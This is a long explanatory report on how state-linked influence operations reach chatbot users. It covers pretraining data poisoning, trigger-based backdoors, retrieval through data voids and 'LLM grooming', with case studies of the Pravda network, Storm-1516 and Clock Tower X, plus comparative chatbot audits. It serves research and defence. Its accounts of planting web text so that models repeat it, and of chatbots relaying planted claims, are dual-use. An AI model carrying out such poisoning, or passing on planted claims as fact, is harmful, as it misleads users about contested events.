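# Language models as targets and vectors in cross-border influence operations

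## What does it mean for a language model to be the target or the vector of an influence operation?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion in another country, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran such operations through newspapers and radio long before the internet, and later through websites and social media. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have asked chatbots their questions instead. A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A chatbot's answers about a war or a border draw largely on text from the open web, where any government can publish.

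Definitions of "influence operation" differ on how much secrecy the term implies. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), an early study of how language models could help propagandists, defines influence operations as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* doesn't require secrecy and counts any organised attempt to affect an audience toward a specific aim, including those by advertisers and celebrities. The difference matters for chatbots because a state broadcaster that publishes its government's line under its own name doesn't hide the source. Its articles may therefore fall outside the narrower definition, but a model can learn from them as well as from covert material.

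A model is a *tool* when operators use it to write their material, a *target* when someone tries to change its answers to other people, and a *vector* when it carries a state's claims to users, whether or not anyone planned that. These roles can overlap. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct, and researchers traced it to a Russia-linked group. By the next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), took this as evidence that AI is now a means of distributing such material as well as producing it. She also thought the group might have benefited by accident, in which case the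 chatbots were vectors without having been targets.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

In an invented case, the state of Lodova governs Brenik, a small border town that neighbouring Karsia claims. Karsia's government maintains that the townspeople voted in 1994 to join Karsia, but no such vote took place. A student in a third country asks a chatbot, "Did Brenik vote to join Karsia?"

The model's answer starts to form months or years before she types anything. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web, with much of it often coming from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Suppose Karsia's news agency has published hundreds of free English articles about a "Brenik referendum" that never happened, and Lodova's papers have hardly mentioned it. The agency can then make "to join Karsia" the most likely continuation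 of "In 1994 Brenik voted" without breaking into any system.

Publishing text online does not guarantee that it will end up in a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies text that an attacker posts as comments on other people's web pages. For the text to reach a model, the page has to accept comments, the crawler and the text-extraction software have to keep them, and the developer's filters have to let the page through. The paper estimates that about 0.13% of pages in Common Crawl would meet all these conditions. That is still roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Any effect on the model can last as long as the model does and can pass to other models built from it.

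Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer sets its manner, refusals and values by training it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. The developer could train the model to call the vote a fabrication, to decline the subject, or to give Karsia's version. A government with power over the developer could insist on any of these. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and, with enough computing power, train a copy in the same ways. The change lasts until someone trains a new version.

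Post-training can also weaken biases a model learned in pretraining. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a competitor in the pretraining data of several small models, then gave the models ordinary assistant training without planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. Commercial chatbots are far larger than any model in that experiment, so the trend may not hold for them.

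Many chatbots also search the web when they receive a question, a step known as retrieval. The model writes a query, such as "Brenik 1994 referendum", a search engine returns pages, and their text becomes part of the model's input. Anyone who can get a page into those results can change the answer, and quickly. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) put pages of invented claims online. Google indexed the pages on an established site, and those the researchers had submitted by hand, within 48 hours. The paper distinguishes between *used* content, which appears in the answer without a link, *cited* content, which appears with one, and pages that the chatbot only *lists* as sources. A page's influence at this step ends when the page disappears or drops in the rankings, or sooner if the company that runs the chatbot blocks the site.

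That company also writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives with every conversation. An instruction to present both sides' claims in any territorial dispute would change the student's answer. Filters, which are separate programs, can check her question or the model's reply and block or replace it. The company can change the instructions and filters for every user within hours, and undo the changes just as quickly.

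An outside contractor working for Karsia can therefore reach the student through pretraining text or retrieved pages without inside help. Post-training, instructions and filters are mostly controlled by the developer, the company running the service, and anyone who can give either of them orders.

### Data voids, from search engines to chatbots

The student's question is hard because almost nobody outside Karsia has written about Brenik in 1994. The same problem arose earlier with search engines. Michael Golebiewski, of Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term *data void* for it in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to searches that turn up few relevant pages, none, or only very bad ones. One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. In February 2018 Bing recorded very few searches for the town, probably Golebiewski and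 boyd's own, and the first page of results was mostly automatically generated weather, directory and property pages. One person with a new website and a little search engine optimisation (adjusting pages so that they rank higher) could have got a page onto that first page, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the next one.

Such a void does little harm while nobody is searching. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another Texas town that few people had looked up, and searches for the name jumped before reporters had much to publish. Users of Twitter and Reddit worked to link the town and the gunman to "Antifa", the far-left anti-fascist movement, and soon got the claim onto the front page of results and into the suggested searches. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but the results page cut off the attribution.

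Someone looking at a page of links can notice that the sites are unfamiliar and that none of them is a newspaper. Guerra and colleagues argue that these warning signs disappear when a chatbot turns the same pages into a few fluent paragraphs. They published a single page on each of 56 invented, harmless topics and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the planted material included a warning or expressed doubt.

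These figures come from questions that already contained the planted terms or claims, as they would if someone had first urged the user to look the matter up. Pages on new sites never appeared unless someone had submitted them to a search engine. The study also had no comparison group reading ordinary search results, so it does not measure how much worse a single answer is than a list of links.

McKenzie Sadeghi (2025) points out in *AI and Data Voids* that a false claim in a private chat leaves no post to flag and no sharing figures to study. Outsiders who track campaigns on social media therefore cannot see how many students got the wrong answer about Brenik.

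### Poisoning, backdoors and grooming

Unlike a data void, which can exist without anyone causing it, *data poisoning* is deliberate. People place material in training data to change a model's behaviour. Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to reach a model's users from attackers who want to damage the model. A Karsian contractor who spreads the referendum story is trying to reach users. One who makes the model answer every question about Brenik with gibberish is damaging the model, and also keeps the student from getting Lodova's account.

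A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might affirm the 1994 vote only when the question uses the Karsian spelling, "Brenjik", and deny it otherwise. Testers who never try that spelling would find nothing wrong.

*LLM grooming*, a newer and looser term, means flooding the web with text meant to make language models repeat a narrative. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. The paper deals with the Pravda network, a large set of automated pro-Russian websites. The group likened grooming to search engine optimisation but distinguished it by its "malign intent". That makes the label hard for outsiders to apply, and the group itself offered two other motives for the network: to saturate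 the web, and to have people meet a claim in several places until it feels true. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who later wrote about grooming with the group, restricted the term to *false* narratives, which would exclude a flood of accurate but one-sided stories about Brenik.

Researchers disagree on whether grooming is a kind of poisoning. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes classical poisoning, which corrupts datasets that a developer has curated, from grooming, which floods public sources. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) classes grooming as a form of poisoning. Danet's distinction is hard to maintain now that Graf and colleagues have described poisoning by an attacker with no more access than an ordinary web user. It seems cleaner to classify the text by where it takes effect. A flood of pages is poisoning if it changes a model through its training data,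 but not if the pages reach users only through retrieval, which leaves the training data untouched.

| | Intent | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data void | None; others may exploit the gap | To exploit it, a page that search engines find | Publish reliable material on the subject |
| Data poisoning | Change a model's behaviour | Anything from ordinary web publishing to control of a dataset | Filter before training; retrain afterwards |
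| Backdoor | Change behaviour only when a trigger appears | As for poisoning, or control of the training itself | Retrain without the planted text; hard to check if the trigger is unknown |
| LLM grooming | Make models repeat a narrative | Many public web pages | Block sites from retrieval; filter training data and retrain |

These remedies have limits in practice. Golebiewski and boyd warned that deleting bad pages from a data void does not close it, because new ones can replace them. Blocking sites has a similar weakness. Sadeghi reports that in May 2025 NewsGuard found some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but were repeating Russian falsehoods from other propaganda sites instead. On training data, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), argues that only a full and very expensive retraining removes harmful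 content from a model. That is probably true of removal, but the post-training results above suggest that cheaper measures can still reduce the content's effect.

### One answer, several possible causes

Suppose the chatbot replies, "Yes, Brenik voted to join Karsia in 1994." A contractor may have planted the claim, but Karsia's news agency may equally have published it for its own readers for years until a crawler collected it. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta that had only been pretrained, by giving it the opening of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article promoted the false story of US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. Ordinary publication could explain all of this without an attack on any model. But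 a text's presence in the archive is not enough for a model to reproduce it. The same test recovered nothing from a covert Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

A third possibility is that the developer is a Karsian company that trained the model to follow its government's line or filters out anything else. NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and Sadeghi reports that all of them identified it as a Russian atrocity except China's DeepSeek, which repeated Beijing's official position. Censorship by the developer could explain that reply, but so could Chinese state media in the training text or search results. A user who sees only the reply can't tell which explanation is right.

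A cited link shows which page the chatbot retrieved, but it may not show where the text came from, and it does not show why someone put the page there. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found copies or near-copies of RT articles on 316 web domains in European Union search results, so a link to an unfamiliar news site may lead to a state broadcaster's article.

Alyukov and colleagues tried to determine whether grooming or data voids led chatbots to cite Pravda sites by looking at which questions produced the references. They expected successful grooming to produce them across all sorts of questions. Instead, the references appeared almost only on narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets had not covered, so the researchers concluded that data voids were the likelier cause. This pattern is evidence against broad contamination, but it doesn't rule out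 a campaign, which could have planted pages that surfaced because other coverage was missing. The researchers acknowledge that some voids may be artificial, and they could not fully rule out hallucination, where a model makes up a falsehood that no source contains.

Someone with access to the system can narrow down where a claim came from. If the Brenik claim disappears whenever web search is off, retrieval probably supplied it. Where a developer releases both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, comparing them shows what post-training added. Neither test reveals a motive, because several hundred articles from Karsia's news agency look the same in a training set whether the editors meant them for readers or for crawlers. Evidence of intent has to come from the people involved, for example through leaked contracts or records of who set up the websites.

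## What have states and their contractors done to reach people through chatbots?

The Pravda network is the best-known campaign that researchers suspect of publishing material to influence language models, though no leaked contract or internal message has confirmed this. Its automated news sites republish pro-Russian material in many languages and are unrelated to the Russian newspapers of the same name.

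### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, came across the network's French site in 2023 and traced it to a family of at least 193 sites. According to VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), the oldest date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the operators added 41 sites, mainly for Russian speakers in Ukraine. In 2023 they launched five more, one each for France, Spain, Poland and the German-speaking countries, and one for Britain and the United States together.

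The sites consist entirely of material that software copies from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates where necessary and publishes around the clock. One French article rendered the name of Catherine Colonna, then the foreign minister, as "The Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in under three months. In November 2023 they averaged about 31,000 visits each.

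Later in February 2024 VIGINUM named the company behind the network as TigerWeb, a web developer in Simferopol, in Russian-annexed Crimea. The evidence for TigerWeb's role is strong. Archived copies of older sites had its logo in the footer, next to the Russian for "development and technical support", and an email address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for a client, but couldn't say who. It saw many similarities to Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but did not assert a link, so the Russian state's role is a hypothesis.

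Researchers at the American Sunlight Project estimated in early 2025 that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. They picked ten of its sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average of 213 up to 97 sites and a full year. Many accounts, including the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, present this estimate as the number of articles published in 2024. The sample was small and uneven. The Guinea-Bissau site had published three articles and the Serbian-language site 1,112, more than half of the total. The sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The true rate may well have been higher, as the group believes, but many of the articles are copies or translations of one another, so the figure overstates how much distinct material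 the network publishes.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its 12 working accounts on X all followed each other. The sites have no search box, their pictures overlap, and their homepages sometimes won't scroll. RT, by comparison, runs a polished site and has spent heavily on finding an audience. The American Sunlight Project inferred from this, and from the launch of the Western-facing sites soon after ChatGPT's release, that the sites were most likely meant for search engине crawlers and programs that gather training data.

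The operators almost certainly had crawlers in mind. VIGINUM found that the French site didn't rank highly for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but came top of Google for narrower ones tied to current events, where data voids occur. TigerWeb sells search promotion as one of its main services, and DFRLab found that the English site provides a sitemap, a directory that lets crawlers find its pages quickly. All of this would help a site get found on Google even if language models didn't exist, so it is too weak to support DFRLab's claim that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of particular models.

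The network's history also weakens the inference. Shevchenko registered 25 sites on a single day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and someone created another 30 within a few minutes in November 2018. The copying and automation are years older than ChatGPT. VIGINUM's first report explained them as ways to reach a wide audience and never mentioned language models, while DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) suggested that republishing also helped Russian material get around sanctions. A commercial motive could also explain the lack of readers. If TigerWeb has a client who pays by volume, it has little reason to fix the scrolling. This is speculation, but it fits the published facts about as well as grooming does.

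The network's reach did expand after ChatGPT. By early 2025 it had sites for most of Europe and much of Africa, and for heads of state and individual languages, including a Basque site that carried nothing specific to the Basque Country. Most of the non-English sites had also added an English option, which multiplied the English copies of each story. An operator targeting training data might well do this, but so might one just trying to fill the web.

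The nearest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who runs fake local news sites. The Decoder quotes him telling a conference there that diverse information "influences the training and the future AI". So at least one pro-Russian propagandist was thinking about training data, but nothing published shows that Dougan directs the Pravda network. Reaching models is probably one of the network's purposes by now, though whether it is the main one is still a guess.

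### The Talarico video

Unlike Pravda, Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group behind the false video about James Talarico, makes a modest number of hoaxes and gets many people to watch them. Microsoft named the group, and researchers at the Media Forensics Hub had attributed at least 52 false stories to it by October 2024, according to PolitiFact. In one of them, a man posing as a former student accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of sexual abuse. The group used the same plot against Brigitte Macron, the wife of France's president. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* put the views of the French hoaxes at 55 million.

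The Talarico video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, and again showed a supposed former student. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, was among those who linked it to Storm-1516. The fact-checkers at Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), on 21 October, that the real Zyon Lewis, whom the video claimed to show, said the man wasn't him.

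Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning. AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of Google's search results, also repeated it, but the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. Brandt writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the models "absorbed" the story. A day is too short to train and release a new model, so the claim must have arrived through retrieval, although AI Overview's citations don't show which page it came from.

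Brandt's explanation is that no authoritative rebuttal existed yet. A test by the US broadcaster NPR a few months earlier fits that explanation. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and outlets close to the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that when NPR later asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all of them corrected the false premise. But the two cases also differed in other ways, including how prominent the subject was.

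Storm-1516 probably benefited by accident, as Brandt thought possible. It had already used the former-student plot on social media in 2024, and the Talarico video did very well there without help. The group may still have learned from the episode, since NewsGuard published the result.

### A contract for "GPT framing"

The best evidence of intent concerns Israel. It is public because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Department of Justice and to file their contracts and the material they distribute. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered a company called Clock Tower X under the act. Its contract promised a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, with at least 80% of the content for people in their teens and twenties and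 at least 50 million views a month. It also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025).

That phrase is unclear. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, took it to mean that the company would build websites to change how models such as ChatGPT discuss Israel. Parscale later confirmed to a reporter that he was using websites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*. He rejected the label "foreign influence campaign" and said he was correcting false claims by Iran.

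The money goes through the advertising group Havas. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the client as the State of Israel via Havas Media Germany, and Clock Tower X named Havas Media Network as its foreign principal in a June 2026 filing. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports that the contract grew from $6 million to $9 million in December 2025. Some of the money pays for work other than websites. The Intercept (2026) found millions of dollars in related payments to other companies, including SparkFire, which makes AI chatbots and was running a mass texting campaign. The contract also calls for the messages to appear on the Salem Media Network, where Parscale is an executive.

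The Washington Examiner identified 11 websites that at first glance look like independent organisations. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker, and Truth About Iran attacks the Iranian government. The sites published hundreds of pages in the weeks after Israel and the United States began their strikes on Iran. In February, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an Allyvia article that presented a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel as a natural fit with Trump's policies. According to the filing, Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel", and all 11 sites carry a similar notice.

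Because of those notices, the campaign falls outside definitions of influence operations that require secrecy. But the notices are much more useful to people who visit the sites than to people who ask a chatbot. A model that retrieves an Allyvia article may repeat its argument without the notice, and software that extracts the main text of a page for training may discard the footer containing it. Neither has been shown to happen with these sites, but the risk follows from how the systems work and would apply equally to an honest government that labelled everything it published.

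The campaign may not have achieved much. The Washington Examiner's reporters couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. Anthropic told them it regularly reviews cases where Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make such cases rarer. A chatbot can use a page without citing it, but nobody has shown that any did so here. Under the contract, Clock Tower X's results will be judged partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, which would be very hard to measure in private chats.

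### Chinese and Iranian campaigns

No comparable contract has come to light for China or Iran. Glassbridge, the Chinese campaign that investigators have checked most closely for effects on models, apparently wasn't designed with them in mind. In 2024 Google attributed it to a group of Chinese public-relations firms that run websites posing as independent news outlets and fill them with state media content. DFRLab found that these sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so the pages DFRLab checked in its archive contained no articles.

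Some of the firms' material reached a language model anyway. The same sites host paid press releases, which load as ordinary text. One advertised a documentary on the Iraq War by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, timed to coincide with a summit on democracy that President Biden was attending in March 2023. Llama 3.1 405B Base, the Meta model that DFRLab had tested on RT's article, reproduced the release almost word for word. PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, had also carried the release, so the model may not have learned it from the Glassbridge sites.

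Most of what is known about Chinese and Iranian operators and chatbots concerns their use of models as tools. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) described accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write long articles in Spanish. News sites in Latin America published the articles, most of them under one person's name. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that the articles criticised the United States and that some appeared as sponsored content.

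Two Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 were cruder. The operators of one probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and wrote comments on X blaming data centres for high electricity bills. The other operation produced cartoons about tariffs, with instructions to show Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Accounts that OpenAI links to it also falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. Hardly anyone responded to either operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts both in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

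OpenAI has a stake in this case because it builds data centres and part of the campaign attacked the company itself. It does acknowledge in its report that the debate about electricity prices is legitimate. It also reports that the accounts that repeated one post were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, which others could check.

The Iranian operation had better access to real readers. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve their articles and draft pitches to editors, and offered the articles to publications that cover international affairs. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The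 operators' social media comments got few likes or replies. OpenAI didn't name the outlets or the people responsible, so outsiders can't check whether chatbots cite the articles.

### False institutes with real scholarship

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in an interview that AI helped propagandists write and translate more but didn't solve their main problem, getting the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Two Russian operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 put most of their effort into that problem and used ChatGPT in a supporting role.

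The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as members and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. The site credited one article by researchers at the Migration Policy Institute to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT had written none of these articles. The operators, who were very likely in Russia, used it for social media posts promoting the site and told it to remove any sign that a Russian speaker had written them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the immediate impact as limited, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

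Several of the institute's supposed experts knew nothing about it. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with it (*OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). Others on the list had died before the institute existed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the list included at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented it at conferences, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

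The Social Research Center, exposed in October 2026, went further by hiring local staff. It claimed to study Latin America's Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. OpenAI believes that Russian operatives ran it through an invented person, and that the staff did their research in good faith without knowing who employed them. Much of what the centre published was therefore original work. Elsewhere in the same campaign, the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw links to a group known as Politology or La Compania, a reported successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence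 campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped to connect Russia with campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it.

OpenAI can read such updates only while operators use its service. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave the developer no prompts to inspect and no account to ban. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for what one operator called "cyber special operations" favours Chinese open-weight models run locally. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that the American Sunlight Project describes as known for generating its content with language models, reportedly also hosts its own models. OpenAI's cases therefore probably over-represent operators who were careless or valued ChatGPT's English more than secrecy.

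### How this material could become a chatbot's source

None of the accounts of OpenAI's 2026 cases describes an attempt to change what chatbots say, and nobody has reported a chatbot citing the Burke Institute or the Social Research Center. What follows is inferred from how retrieval and training work.

Chatbots have already used false news outlets as sources. In 2024 NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about stories from Dougan's network, which by then had 167 websites posing as local American newspapers. According to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024), the chatbots often cited those websites as reliable and repeated as fact a false story about a wiretap at Trump's Florida home. A research institute with footnotes and named professors would probably look at least as trustworthy as a local paper.

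The sovereignty index is probably the Burke Institute's most useful asset for reaching people through chatbots. Few organisations rank countries by sovereignty, so a chatbot asked for such a ranking would find few other sources. If a search returned the institute's page, the chatbot could present the ranking as an expert finding. The stolen scholarship would help by surrounding the index with competent academic prose, which might lead a search engine, or a person compiling a list of approved sites, to treat the whole website as reliable.

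The copied articles might have less effect in training data. Developers commonly remove duplicates, which would include a copy of a Cambridge University Press article. They also score pages for quality, often one page at a time, in which case a good article on migration doesn't raise the score of a polemic about France on the same site. The Social Research Center's original research would be more likely to pass both steps, but it might not push a model toward Russian positions, because honest research on the Indian diaspora may contain nothing about Ukraine.

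Articles in real outlets avoid most of these obstacles. The seven Iranian journalists got their work onto sites that search engines had already indexed. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, planted pages did clearly better on such sites. A developer can block the Pravda domains without losing much, but blocking a real magazine over a few false bylines would also remove everything else it publishes. The Spanish articles from the Chinese operation have the same advantage, except where a "sponsored" label identifies them as paid content.

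Pravda content can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia. On 23 December 2023, an editor added two Pravda pages as sources to a day-old French Wikipedia article about a naval operation in the Red Sea. VIGINUM spotted the links but didn't say whether the editor had any connection with the network. A chatbot that retrieved the article would have received a Wikipedia page, probably with no mention of the Telegram channels from which Pravda had copied its text.

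Exposure doesn't necessarily remove a source either. The Burke Institute's website was still online two days after OpenAI published its findings. By then the byline on the migration article had changed from the food scientist to Kate Hooper, one of the real authors, so a reader or a program checking it would find nothing wrong.

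## How often do chatbots repeat foreign propaganda, and why?

Researchers usually measure how often chatbots repeat foreign propaganda by asking them about false claims that a government's outlets have spread, then sorting the answers by whether they repeat the claim. Their results range from 5% to 71%, mostly because the research groups chose different questions and disagreed about what counts as repeating a claim.

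The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), which tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Analysts asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: as an innocent user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in the rest. Less than seven weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim.

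The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates news sites for disinformation risk, reported the highest rates. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

Three other audits look mainly at the sources that chatbots use. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, counted answers that cited Russian state outlets or sites tied to Russian intelligence or covert operations. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also counted outlets aligned with China, Qatar, Turkey and others. Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, based their questions on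 articles by one Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien reported their results for Euronews in July 2026, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

| Audit | Models | Questions | Languages | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 15 false claims, each phrased three ways; 450 answers | English in the published examples | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
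| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 yes-or-no questions; 416 answers | English | Confirming the claim; separately, linking to a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini, Grok | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine; 300 answers | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
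| FDD, tested October–November 2025 | ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 | About 180 on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | English in the published examples | Citing a state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | Five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 | 50 claims from ten articles; 3,000 answers | English, French, German | Endorsing the material or treating it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
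| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage; 128 answers each | English in the published examples | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70%; 71% |

### Which questions, and how leading

GDI's rates are high partly because its researchers deliberately asked about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have hardly covered. That is a reasonable way to learn how a chatbot behaves in a data void, but it can't show how often users encounter one. None of the six groups drew its questions from what people really ask. Alyukov and colleagues think users seldom see this material, since someone has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. They are probably right, but confirming it would require the companies' usage data.

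The choice of subject can't explain the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% in Alyukov and colleagues' study. Five of their 13 questions used claims from NewsGuard's report, and another five were at least as obscure, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They collected 32 answers to each question. Even if all 21 false answers had concerned the five claims from NewsGuard, the rate for those claims would have been only 13%.

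Phrasing probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, although Donald Trump's social media app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbots to begin with a yes or no. NewsGuard also wrote a third of its prompts as a user who wanted misinformation, sometimes including instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Writing propaganda on request is a problem, but it doesn't mislead the person who asked for it.

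ISD's audit gives the clearest measure of the effect of phrasing because Maristany de las Casas kept the subjects fixed. One neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. The biased version asked when Ukraine would surrender, given its recruitment problems. The version he called malicious came from a supposed journalist who wanted examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street". Across all subjects, the chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Some of this increase would happen with any search tool. Russian outlets publish a great deal about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, so a request for a list of such crimes is likely to match their pages.

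Language made little difference in that audit, which covered only five West European languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-responses as failures. A chatbot that searches in the user's language depends on the sources that publish in that language, which may explain the high failure rates in these two.

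### Timing and web search

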